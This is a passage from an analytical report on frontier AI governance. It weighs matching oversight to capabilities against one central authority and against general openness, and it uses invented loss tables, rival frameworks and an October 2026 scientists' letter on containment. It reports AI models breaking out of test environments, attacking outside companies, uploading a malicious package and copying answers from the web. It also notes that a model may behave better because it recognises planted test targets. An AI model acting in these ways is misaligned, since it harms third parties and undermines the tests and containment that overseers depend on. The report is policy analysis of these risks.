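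Good behaviour in a test is ambiguous for the same reason. OpenAI took the hardest tasks from the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face attack and planted tempting targets in the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went after the targets in 56% of these tests, and Astra never did. Astra may be better behaved, as OpenAI believes, or better at recognising planted targets, and the result alone doesn't show which.

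A regulator could avoid some of these difficulties by using training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training a model, as a stand-in for capability. A developer can estimate it in advance, and the model can't manipulate it. But Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, points out that much recent progress has come from refining models after their main training and from letting them reason for longer when they answer. A rule based only on training compute will miss some of that progress. It could also exempt a small model trained on data about dangerous viruses while covering a large one trained on data about particle collisions. Compute is more useful for deciding which models to test than for deciding how to govern them.

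In November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed another stand-in, recommending that shared thresholds be based on perplexity, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower figure means better prediction. If a model typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in four, its perplexity is 4. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that the values are hard to compare between laboratories and don't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's published values.

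### How much error matching can survive

To see how accurate the judgements have to be, suppose a society has to govern 100 AI capabilities, of which 80 are harmless, 15 intermediate and 5 severe. All the numbers in this example are invented. The table gives the loss from each capability under each structure, counting both the damage people suffer and the benefits they miss because of restrictions.

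| Type of capability | Number | Open | Federated | Tightly controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 80 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Intermediate | 15 | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| Severe | 5 | 100 | 20 | 2 |
| **Total loss** | 100 | 590 | 275 | 455 |

If the society must choose one structure for everything, the federated one is best, with a total loss of 275. If it can match every capability to the right structure, it leaves harmless capabilities open, puts intermediate ones under a federated structure and tightly controls severe ones. The total loss is then 0 + 15 + 10 = 25, which is 250 lower.

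The saving disappears if all 100 capabilities are in one model that can have only one governance structure. The best total is then 275 again, however well anyone judges the risks.

If the capabilities are separable but evaluators mistake some of the severe ones for harmless ones and release them openly, each mistake raises the loss from 2 to 100. When evaluators misjudge a share *e* of the severe capabilities, the total loss is 25 + (5 × 98 × *e*), or 25 + 490*e*. Matching therefore does better than the best uniform structure, which has a loss of 275, as long as evaluators misjudge less than about 51% of the severe capabilities.

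That generous allowance depends on a limit to the damage. If a severe capability costs 1,000 under openness instead of 100, the total is 25 + 4,990*e*, and matching stops paying at an error rate of about 5%. There are only five severe capabilities, so a single mistake is already 20%. Matching also costs something to run. If that costs 150, the limits fall further:

| Loss from each severe capability released openly | Highest tolerable error rate if matching costs nothing to run | Highest tolerable error rate if it costs 150 |
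|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 51% | about 20% |
| 1,000 | about 5% | about 2% |

Running costs can be substantial. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the model activity it covers. A uniform strict system would also need such monitoring, so only part of the expense counts against matching. The work of classifying capabilities and arguing over borderline cases is specific to matching.

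The table may also understate the loss from a severe capability under tight control, which it puts at 2. The Hugging Face attack happened inside a tightly controlled project, which is a reason to doubt that figure. If the figure were 30, the federated structure would be better for severe capabilities, and the total for perfect matching would rise from 25 to 115.

Nobody knows how often capabilities are misjudged, and the rate is hard to estimate because a dangerous capability that the tests missed looks like a harmless one until somebody uses it.

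### Starting strict or starting open

The opposite mistake, putting a harmless capability under tight control, causes a loss of only 5 in the example. It takes about 20 such mistakes to equal the loss from openly releasing one severe capability, or about 200 if that loss is 1,000.

This supports acting before evaluators are certain. Suppose a capability is either harmless or severe, and evaluators put the chance that it is severe at *p*. The expected loss is 100*p* under openness, 2 + 18*p* under a federated structure and 5 − 3*p* under tight control. Openness is best only if *p* is below about 2.4%, and tight control is best if *p* is above about 14%. If the loss from a severe capability under openness is 1,000 instead of 100, openness is best only if *p* is below about 0.2%. OpenAI reasoned similarly in August when it tightened its controls because it could not rule out that Astra was Critical.

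The order in which strict and loose rules are tried also matters, because an institution can relax strict rules later, as NIH did for recombinant DNA, but nobody can recall published weights. A company that keeps the weights can start with wide access and narrow it after an incident, but users will still have any exploits or designs they saved.

Starting with strict rules makes sense only if someone later relaxes them. Suppose the losses in the table recur every year, and a society keeps all 100 capabilities under tight control for a time before moving to perfect matching. Its losses are 455 in each strict year and 25 in each later year. Over ten years, losses under a uniform federated structure would total 2,750, so the society would do better with that structure if the strict period lasted more than about 5.8 years.

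A needless restriction can easily persist. The public will blame an official who relaxes a rule just before a disaster, but few people notice the drug that a restricted model would have helped to find. Companies that already have approval may like a rule that keeps out competitors. An official who demands proof that a capability is absent will never relax a restriction, since tests can't prove that. A more realistic condition is evidence that safeguards withstand attack, or that defenders have repaired the flaws a model can exploit.

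The rules can set such conditions from the start. Bengio and colleagues want requirements that take effect automatically when AI reaches certain capability milestones and relax if progress slows. Xavier proposes that public bodies review their controls at fixed intervals, such as every three or six months, and look at near misses as well as incidents. With a fixed review date, someone has to defend a restriction that would otherwise continue because nobody had reconsidered it.

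Companies have their own reason to loosen restrictions, because needless refusals annoy customers. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wanted, and planned to widen access afterwards. Anthropic kept most of Fable 5's cyber restrictions for Fable 5.1 but allowed every user to look for flaws in source code. A company is therefore more likely than an official to drop a restriction, whether or not it serves a purpose.

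### When the developer is the judge

The company that rates a model's danger usually also wants to sell the model, and a lower rating means fewer delays, cheaper safeguards and more customers. This conflict of interest matters most when the evidence is unclear. Anthropic tested how well a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards could run political influence campaigns, and the score fell in the range Anthropic associates with its second tier of harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test seemed too easy for current models and used simulated people. Both objections are reasonable, but Anthropic had the most to lose from a high rating and interpreted the score itself.

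A developer can also change the threshold. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* reports that Anthropic's earlier definition of CB-2 concerned help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", while the revised one requires a model to substitute for world-leading specialists. Anthropic called this a clarification. The new wording is more precise and may be what the company always meant, but it also seems harder for a model to meet.

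OpenAI's framework lets the company lower its requirements if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm the facts, judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce it publicly, and it must remain more protective than the rival. The last condition makes OpenAI's minimum level of protection depend on what a less careful developer does. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online critique, welcomes the framework's attention to misaligned models inside the company but objects that the framework "isn't much of a commitment", because it generally doesn't specify how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work.

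Developers don't always let self-interest decide their assessments. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and then gave the model its highest rating. Anthropic raised its estimate of the catastrophic risk posed by its models' own misbehaviour from very low to low, because incidents in cyber evaluations had made it less certain. Developers also have some incentive to give high ratings, since a Critical rating in cybersecurity advertises how capable a model is.

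Outsiders can check some of these judgements, but largely on the companies' terms. Anthropic ran most of the tests of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 itself. When METR evaluated an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published. Bengio and colleagues want regulators to require that outside auditors have access from the start of a model's development. They also want developers to have to prove that their plans keep risks acceptable, and to be liable if their safety claims are false, which would make an overly lenient rating expensive for the company that gave it.

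OpenAI wants common standards because it now makes important safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals apply comparable standards. InfoCom notes that OpenAI's proposal does not specify who would enforce the thresholds or what role governments would play. If each company kept rating its own models, the one that interpreted its test results most leniently would still have an advantage under a shared threshold.

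## One central institution for all advanced AI

A developer can gain an advantage by interpreting its own test results leniently, but only if nobody with authority over it checks the interpretation. A single institution with power over every developer could remove that advantage. Supporters of central control think it would also solve problems that separate regimes can't.

### Why one authority might be necessary

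The best argument for a central institution starts with how companies make frontier models. The same chips, staff and training run produce a model's ability to hack and its ability to translate, so whoever governs the training run governs everything the model can do. Because a general-purpose model's abilities are hard to separate, the case for matching governance to each problem is weaker and the case for a single authority is stronger. If someone has to make one decision for all of a model's abilities, several regulators with different remits may only get in each other's way.

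Chips are also easier to count than AI abilities are to measure. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, point out that frontier training currently takes many thousands of advanced chips, which makes a project easier for other countries to detect. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, note that the United States, Japan and the Netherlands already restrict sales of certain AI chips and chip-making equipment to China.

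Containment is a weakest-link problem, so every additional developer is another place where it can fail. InfoCom's *Έκκληση επιστημόνων για απομόνωση μοντέλων AI μετά τις παραβιάσεις σε δοκιμές* (2026) lists incidents that year during tests at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Anthropic searched more than 141,000 test runs and found three cases in which Claude models had broken into real companies, because a testing partner's environment had mistakenly been left connected to the internet. Two of the companies learned of the break-ins from Anthropic. In one case Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software, and the package reached 15 systems. Meta's Muse Spark broke into an outside company after a similar mistake, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around the limits of its test environment to copy answers from a public website. A rule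 that applied only to the most careful developer would not have covered most of these incidents.

Separate regimes also let developers choose between them. If one country forbids connecting an untested model to the internet and another allows it, a company can move its testing to the second. This is a form of forum shopping, the practice of choosing whichever institution will treat one most favourably.

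But the argument from chips weakens over time. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computing cost of reaching a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a capability that costs $1 billion to train would cost $10 million four years later. An authority that watched only billion-dollar projects would soon miss it, and if it kept lowering its limit to keep up, it would end up supervising universities and small companies.

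The argument also does not cover every AI system. It does not justify putting CERN's physics model under the same authority as Astra, and a supporter who exempts the physics model has begun to sort systems by risk.

### What happened to other international regimes

In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) looked for lessons in the history of trade, environmental and other agreements. They call governance centralised when a single umbrella body has authority over an issue, and they treat centralisation as a matter of degree. Trade is highly centralised under the World Trade Organization (WTO), whereas hundreds of separate treaties cover the environment.

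*Political power* favours a central body. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, encouraged industry to replace ozone-destroying chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases. No institution had the authority to settle the conflict between ozone and climate policy, and governments took almost three decades to agree on an amendment. The WTO is so powerful that negotiators of environmental treaties avoid trade measures for fear of conflicting with its rules. Such power is valuable only if the rules are good, because an AI authority with poor rules could deter other institutions from adopting better ones.

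A central institution would also be more *efficient*. Each environmental treaty has its own meetings, reports and secretariat, and poorer countries struggle to take part in all of them. Separate AI bodies would compete for scarce machine learning specialists, and small campaign groups couldn't afford to attend every meeting.

*Slowness* counts against a central institution. Governments negotiated the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases for three years, and it took another eight to enter into force, far longer than GPT-3 stayed at the frontier of AI. Trade talks slowed as more countries joined. In 1947, 19 countries took 8 months to cut tariffs by 26%, while the round that began in 1986 took 91 months to achieve a 38% cut among 125 parties. Cihon and colleagues expect talks about a new technology to be especially hard when a few states have much more at stake than the others, or when companies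 know much more than governments. Both are true of AI.

A central body can also be *brittle*, failing to adapt when circumstances change. The International Labour Organization, for example, had great difficulty reforming its procedures in the 1990s. A single body also gives lobbyists a single target, and Cihon and colleagues cite undue corporate influence on the World Health Organization during the 2009 flu pandemic. Fragmented systems are open to lobbying too, because rich companies and states can afford to send people to every forum. But a fragmented system would fail as badly only if all its parts failed at once. Expiry dates and regular renegotiation could make a central body less brittle.

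The hardest trade-off may be between *breadth and depth*, or how many states join and how much the rules require of them. Negotiators limited the legal obligations in the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change so that the United States could join without a Senate vote, but the country later withdrew. Some scholars argue that a smaller American-led partnership helped rather than hindered climate governance, because it got voluntary commitments from countries that the Kyoto Protocol didn't bind.

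A recent AI declaration has limited breadth and depth. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* describes the "Paris call" of November 2026, whose signatories include six countries and ten AI companies. The companies promised to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut systems down when things go wrong. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, and it was unclear how anyone would enforce the promises.

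Containment may require fewer countries to agree than climate policy does. A treaty has to include the countries whose companies can train frontier models, and there are few of those. But any one of them could wreck the agreement by staying out.

*Forum shopping* has a mixed record. Developed countries resisted a United Nations trade body's attempts to deal with intellectual property, pushed the subject to the World Intellectual Property Organization, and then moved it to the WTO over the protests of developing countries. Campaigners against landmines also changed forums, which led to the Ottawa Treaty banning the weapons. A central AI body would prevent developers from seeking out the most lenient regulator, but reformers would have no other forum to turn to if that body stopped working.

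*Policy coordination* is easier within one body, although separate bodies sometimes coordinate on their own. Many regional and sectoral trade agreements eventually came together in the WTO, but this took decades, and a containment failure could do a lot of damage in that time.

Cihon and colleagues conclude that the design of a central institution matters more than centralisation itself. They warn that locking in an inadequate institution could be "a fate worse than fragmentation". An ineffective body that survives can block better efforts, and one that fails publicly can discredit the next proposal. The real obstacle may also be rivalry between states, which a new institution would not remove. The International Monetary Fund and the World Bank had express American support, so their success may owe more to a powerful state's backing than to centralisation.

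These cases are only illustrations, since trade and the environment differ in many ways besides their institutions. They still count against the most ambitious version of the uniform approach. Cihon and colleagues suggest that a central body might work well if it handled a coherent set of issues, such as high-risk military uses or large computing resources, rather than everything that people call AI.

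### What the central designs would control

Proposals for a central institution differ greatly in what they would put under its control. Ho and colleagues, who included researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities, described four possible international bodies. Other proposals would centralise development itself:

| Design | What it would control | Existing or past model |
|---|---|---|
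| Commission on Frontier AI | Nothing directly, since it would build expert agreement on risks and benefits | The UN's climate science panel |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Safety standards, and possibly compliance and inputs such as chips | International aviation and nuclear agencies |
| Frontier AI Collaborative | Its own advanced systems and who gets access to them | Gavi, the vaccine alliance |
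| AI Safety Project | Its own safety research | CERN |
| Single Western project | All Western development of the most advanced AI | The Manhattan Project |
| Off Switch and Halt | Dangerous AI development everywhere, including the power to stop it | None of this scope |

Of the first four, only the governance organisation would make rules for other developers, and even it might not monitor them. Ho and colleagues thought it would struggle to keep its standards up to date and to persuade countries to join. The problem for the collaborative is that a system that helps a poor country develop medicines may also help someone make a weapon. Advising, policing, distributing and researching call for different kinds of organisation, which is a reason to match institutions to tasks even at the international level.

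The last design comes from Barnett and Scher, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit. They think the current course of AI development is likely to end in catastrophe, including human extinction. They want governments to build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional capacity to stop dangerous AI work worldwide. Governments would later use it to impose a halt, possibly for decades, until developers could proceed safely.

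They compare this with three other scenarios. In a "US National Project", the American government races to build advanced AI and gain control over its development everywhere. "Light-Touch" leaves development to private companies with few rules. Under "Threat of Sabotage", countries slow each other down by threatening to wreck rival projects. Barnett and Scher rate how much of each risk the scenarios carry:

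| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting authoritarian rule or other bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

The ratings are judgements by people who already favour a halt. They are still useful because the first two scenarios are both highly centralised but differ on every risk except misuse. The central authority stops dangerous work in one scenario and races to finish it in the other. Anyone arguing that central control is safer therefore needs to say what the authority would do with its power.

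Even the strictest proposals distinguish between kinds of AI. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues call for one authority over the most dangerous work rather than one structure for all AI. They would stop dangerous advances but preserve access to current applications they consider safe.

### A project with no rivals

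Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Hadshar and Davidson, considers what would happen if the West merged its efforts to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches the most capable people at essentially all economically useful mental work. Forethought is a research group that studies the arrival of AGI. Hadshar and Davidson find it very unclear whether a merger would be good or bad, but they tentatively guess it would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power.

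Rival companies check each other, partly without intending to. Their engineers know enough to doubt a competitor's claims, and they benefit from exposing its malpractice. If the companies merged, those engineers would work for the same project. Competition also pushes companies to sell their best systems to the public, whereas a monopoly could keep them for itself. A single project would probably also have closer ties to the government, since a president has limited attention to divide between projects. The state and the developer would then be less able to restrain each other.

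At the extreme, a small group could use the project to seize power. Insiders might train its systems to have "secret loyalties" to one person or faction, and there would be fewer independent experts to find out. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers whether the first project to build AGI could in practice become a world government. That would require an extremely rapid acceleration in AI progress, which may never happen. Even without it, concentration could do damage, because each supplier of persuasive AI can influence public debate more when there are fewer of them.

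Businesses have made a more ordinary version of the complaint. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wanted the US government to relax antitrust rules so that companies could work together on safety. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, called this a red flag and accused a few Silicon Valley firms of trying to "pull up the ladder behind them", according to CityNews' *As the debate over AI's safety rages on around the world* (2026). Gomez has a commercial interest in keeping the market open to competitors, but his objection could still be right.

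One reply is to limit the project to initial training and safety tests. It could then share its models with many private companies, which would adapt them and compete to sell them. The law could also forbid it to lobby politicians, buy advertising or invest in the media. Hadshar and Davidson think such limits would be less robust than competition. Competitors may drive a company that ignores them out of business, but legal and policy limits restrain a monopoly only if someone is still strong enough to enforce them.

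Another reply is to share ownership among countries. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) proposes an American-led project modelled on Intelsat, the organisation that set up the first global communications satellite network. The United States would run the project day to day, and other countries would have real influence over a small number of decisions. Washington would find this easier to accept than a project that needed every country's consent for every decision. But votes alone would do little to restrain a government that already had the model's weights. Partners can restrain the leading country only if they hold something it needs, such as chips or data centres, or can refuse it access to the finished system.

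The most convincing reply is to separate building AI from checking it. Several companies would keep developing AI, but each would need a central body's approval before training a much more capable system. The companies' engineers could still expose one another's failures, and the central body would have no powerful model of its own to misuse. It could still favour established companies or come under one government's influence, but regulatory capture of this kind is a familiar problem.

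Several developers would still hold dangerous weights under this arrangement, so it gives up one advantage of a single project, though that advantage is uncertain. In the earlier example, ten laboratories had about an 82% chance of all keeping their copies secure for a year, and a single laboratory with the same security would have a 98% chance. But the single laboratory would also be a more attractive target, and if stronger attacks reduced its chance below 82%, the merger would make theft more likely. Hadshar and Davidson add that a very large project has more staff and buildings to protect, although it would also have more money and government help to protect them.

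### Whether one project would slow the race

A merger would end most competition between Western companies, which now have a reason to cut corners on safety to finish first. The safety gain may be smaller than it looks, because teams within a project can also race each other and regulation could slow companies without a merger. Competition also sometimes helps safety, since companies publish safety research and examine rivals' products partly to look more responsible.

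Centralizing AI development could lengthen or shorten the United States' lead over China. Suppose the United States is 36 months from some level of capability and China is 42 months away. If pooling Western chips saves the United States 6 months, its lead doubles from 6 months to 12, and the American project has time to stop and run more tests. But if China responds by merging its own projects and saves 8 months, the United States arrives in 30 months and China in 34. The lead shrinks to 4 months, and both countries have less time to prepare.

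These numbers are invented, and the real ones could be better or worse. Bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas might slow a single Western project. China might also try harder to steal its weights or to interrupt the supply of chips, for example by blockading Taiwan. Hadshar and Davidson add that if a government merges its companies to beat China, its leaders will find it hard to justify pausing just before the finish, even with a comfortable lead.

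Their best guess is that the race would intensify. Barnett and Scher disagree with them about much else, but also associate a national project with an arms race. A single project for one bloc therefore seems a poor way to reduce racing between states. An international authority could do better if it included both rivals and let each verify what the other was doing.

A central institution for all advanced AI was a distant prospect in late 2026. *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (Karadeglija, 2026) reported that 20 countries, including Canada, Germany and South Africa, wanted UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crossed capability thresholds. On the day they published their statement, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

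### The scientists' letter of October 2026

On 13 October 2026, about 400 scientists, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, published an open letter with a narrower request about "cyber-capable" models, which can find and exploit software flaws. David Lie, a University of Toronto professor who signed it, said the scientists were concerned about models breaking containment during tests, according to BetaKit's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*. By 19 October the letter had 499 signatures.

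dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet* quotes the three recommendations. Organisations that develop, deploy or test cyber-capable models should adopt highly reliable containment and, at first, air-gap the models by default, which means disconnecting them from outside networks. An international body should set standards for safer ways to give models outside access, and should track containment failures. Developers should have to report security incidents involving such failures to this body, and the public should eventually learn of them.

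An air gap would have closed the route that OpenAI's agents took to the internet before they attacked Hugging Face. A rule requiring one might not have helped Anthropic, whose partner left a test environment online by mistake. Someone has to inspect the environment before the test begins to catch that kind of mistake. The incident register might help other developers, since Anthropic's and Meta's tests failed in similar ways and a third company could learn what to look for.

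The letter partly supports having one authority for all AI. The scientists want a single international body because a model that escapes in one country can attack computers in another, and CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* reported that they consider voluntary commitments insufficient. But the body would only apply strict rules to a particular capability and relax them once safer methods existed, which is much closer to the matched approach. The recommendations would not let it decide who may build AI or whether a laboratory may publish a model for particle physics.

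Whether the body stayed limited to one problem would depend on how "cyber-capable" is defined. The recommendations set no capability threshold for the term, and Anthropic's mainstream Opus 5.5 already outscores the restricted Mythos 5.1 in simulated cyber operations. If the body covered every model that strong, it would set containment rules for most frontier models, including ones that people use mainly to write emails. A company can't air-gap a model and also sell access to it over the internet, so a broad definition would very quickly force the body to write standards for everyday products. It could then become the general regulator of advanced AI without any government having chosen that.

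Yann LeCun, another prominent AI researcher, did not sign. He has argued that the recent incidents were mainly engineering failures, not evidence of a threat to human existence. The signatories partly agree, and blamed some incidents on "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices", according to *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI*. Safety inspectors look for ordinary engineering failures, so this explanation is compatible with the signatories' proposal, but it weakens any argument from the incidents that all AI needs one controller.

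The narrow scope also makes the request easier to carry out, because a laboratory could disconnect a test environment without waiting for a treaty. In September 2025, by contrast, more than 200 prominent people called for international "red lines" on AI, with strong enforcement, by the end of 2026. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* noted that they didn't specify the red lines, and expected American opposition to prevent much progress.

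### The case for living with fragmentation

Some people would rather give up on a global system. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Fragmentation in AI Governance Is the New Normal. Time to Embrace It* predicts that governance will increasingly emerge where people use AI, such as in pharmaceutical laboratories and in banks that make credit decisions. Embracing fragmentation is reasonable advice about adopting AI, the paper's subject, but it helps little with frontier development, because a banking regulator cannot stop an AI company's test from breaking into someone else's computers.

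A better defence of fragmentation draws on the history that Cihon and colleagues describe. Several institutions can try different rules at the same time, and if one makes a mistake, the others don't have to follow it. A few willing countries can act while the great powers argue. Governments can also merge separate bodies later, but may find it very difficult to replace a central one that isn't working.

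But separate institutions depend on the cooperation of whichever country has the leading developers. For a time the Trump administration blocked American laboratories from giving Britain's AISI early access to their models. CNA reported that the administration lifted the block two days before the scientists published their letter. A treaty could give an inspector firmer rights, although a country could still withdraw from it.

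Cihon and colleagues propose monitoring three things before deciding whether to centralise further: whether the separate bodies contradict each other, coordinate, and fill gaps. The governments and companies that signed the Paris call coordinated to some extent, but containment remained a gap. Canada had been promoting a "technology stability board", which Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* describes as a body that would evaluate models before release. The proposal is based on the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system and makes recommendations.

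On 3 December, almost five months after the attack on Hugging Face, Canada's AI minister called the need for the board urgent but did not say whether it would definitely be created, according to Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026). If the board can only make recommendations, a developer that ignores them could still put everyone else's networks at risk.

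## Openness as the rule for all AI

Unlike a global regulator, openness does not require rival governments to agree, because a single developer can publish a model for anyone to obtain, run and alter. Supporters of general openness would make this the rule for all AI, including the most capable models.

Few people argue that all AI should be open without exception. The computer scientist Andy Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, wants researchers outside the big companies to be able to work at the frontier, but he rejects "openness at all costs". Z.ai, a Chinese company that publishes the weights of its main models, held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks in August 2026 while it tested and strengthened its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The case for openness everywhere rests on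 four claims that milder positions also rely on.

### Scrutiny, defence and power

The first claim is that outsiders find faults that a developer misses or hides. Konwinski credits the progress of medicine and aviation to people who could openly challenge assumptions and discover mistakes. He also cites a 2026 policy under which Anthropic could silently worsen its product's answers when a user seemed to be training a competing AI system. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers criticised it. A company can't worsen answers in this way when people run the model on their own computers.

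But although openness makes it easier to discover that a model helps people do harm, it does not make the fault possible to correct. Users of open-source software install the corrected version after someone finds a security flaw, because they want to protect themselves. If someone finds that an open-weight model helps people make weapons, the developer can publish a safer version, but anyone who wants a weapon will keep the old one.

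The second claim is that defenders and researchers need the tools. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the guardrails on leading American models stopped them from helping with the investigation, so Hugging Face used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 instead. Z.ai concludes that a world with "only open attack surfaces" also needs "an open shield". It says its models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them of critical or high severity, and it offers to scan open-source projects for bugs.

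Z.ai could provide that scanning service without publishing any weights, as Anthropic does with Mythos 5. The Hugging Face case is better evidence for openness, because the company needed help at once and the closed models refused. An access programme might have met the same need, but only if Hugging Face had already joined.

When a defensive system is open, attackers can use it too. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* also quotes a critic, Papadatos, who calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't.

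The third claim is that control concentrates power. Konwinski fears a "permissioned frontier", where a few companies decide who may do advanced research. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, adds that open models let small businesses choose among suppliers, often at a lower price. Publishing models helps reduce dependence on a few suppliers, but the developers who can afford to train a frontier model still decide what it learns. Konwinski therefore wants a research commons with its own computing power and public money, though he concedes that its budget would not match those of the largest companies.

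The fourth claim is that restricted capabilities soon spread anyway. If so, a restriction burdens honest users and barely delays anyone else. Unlike the other three, this claim is about something researchers can measure.

### How far open models trail

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines results from many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In May 2026 it estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The average gap was 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from Moonshot, scored 151.6 in April, slightly below the 153.5 of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released the previous November. The scores are imprecise, and the plausible range for Kimi K2.6, 148 to 159, overlaps with the range for GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released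 three days later.

AISI's separate July study of cyber skills, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, matches each open model with a closed model that performed about as well and counts the months between their releases. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. In AISI's 32-step simulated network attack, it got as far on average as Claude Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months earlier. AISI gives the second comparison less weight because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks.

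Two other estimates are similar. The Decoder reported a Lyptus Research study that measured how long a person would need to do the cyber tasks a model can do. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an October analysis of GLM-5.3, then the best open-weight model on the institute's cyber index.

| Measured by | Test | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Combined score on many benchmarks | 4 months on average |
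| AISI, July 2026 | 70 short cyber tasks | 4 months for GLM-5.2, 5 for DeepSeek V4-Pro |
| AISI, July 2026 | Simulated network attack | Just under 7 months for GLM-5.2 |
| Lyptus Research, 2026 | 291 cyber tasks | 5.7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Combined cyber score | 6 to 7 months for GLM-5.3 |

AISI had estimated the gap at 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so the gap narrowed on its tests. But AISI warns that this doesn't predict how soon open models will repeat the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. American and British government testers found a wide gap in July when they gave another Moonshot model, Kimi K3, 41 tasks that involved attacking hardened software. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running its own code, while the best closed models, without their safeguards, did so on 20 tasks on average. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*,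 from the education company DeepLearning.AI, suggests that the alarm about open models may therefore exceed the threat.

A later result makes that less reassuring. Software makers sometimes publish the code of a security fix before users receive the update. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes for the Firefox browser into working one-click exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. An attacker needs only a model that can beat the target's defences, so a model half a year behind the frontier can still be dangerous.

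The claim about spread is therefore roughly right, at least for general ability and the cyber skills tested so far. But open models catch up partly because companies such as Z.ai choose to publish them. If every developer able to train such a model withheld its weights, the lag would be much longer. The claim is a good argument against a restriction that one company or country imposes alone, but much weaker against one that all the leading developers share.

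### What a few months are worth

A temporary restriction can still be useful if defenders have the model while attackers wait. Suppose a restricted model can find 1,000 serious flaws in widely used software, and defenders get access on the first day. When an equally capable open model appears, the number of flaws left depends on how quickly they make repairs. These figures are invented:

| Time defenders need to repair half the remaining flaws | Flaws left after 4 months | Flaws left after 7 months |
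|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 250 | 88 |
| 12 months | 794 | 667 |

A four-month delay removes three-quarters of the danger at the faster rate but only about a fifth at the slower rate, in which case honest users go without the model for little gain. Restricting cyber capabilities is therefore most useful when the companies and volunteers who maintain important software get early access and users install updates promptly. Z.ai's two-week delay would remove about 15% of the flaws even at the faster rate.

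Restricting each new model in turn would keep defenders with approved access some months ahead of people who rely on downloads, instead of giving them only one period to make repairs. Defenders whom the companies turn away would not get this advantage, and Hugging Face's experience shows that these defenders can include the victims of an attack.

Delay helps less against biological weapons because a few months aren't enough to prepare vaccines and stockpiles against many possible diseases. Still, if public access to a capability created a 3% chance of a catastrophe each year, withholding it for four months would reduce the risk once, by about one percentage point. That is worth a lot when the catastrophe is an epidemic, but it only postpones the problem. The case for delay is even weaker for persuasion, because defenders have no flaw to repair in the meantime.

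### The assessments of 2024

The idea of judging open models by marginal risk, the risk they add to existing dangers, owes much to *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), by Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues. They proposed assessing it in six steps: identifying the threat, describing the existing risk, describing the existing defences, looking for evidence that open models add to the risk, considering how hard the new risk would be to defend against, and stating the remaining uncertainties and assumptions.

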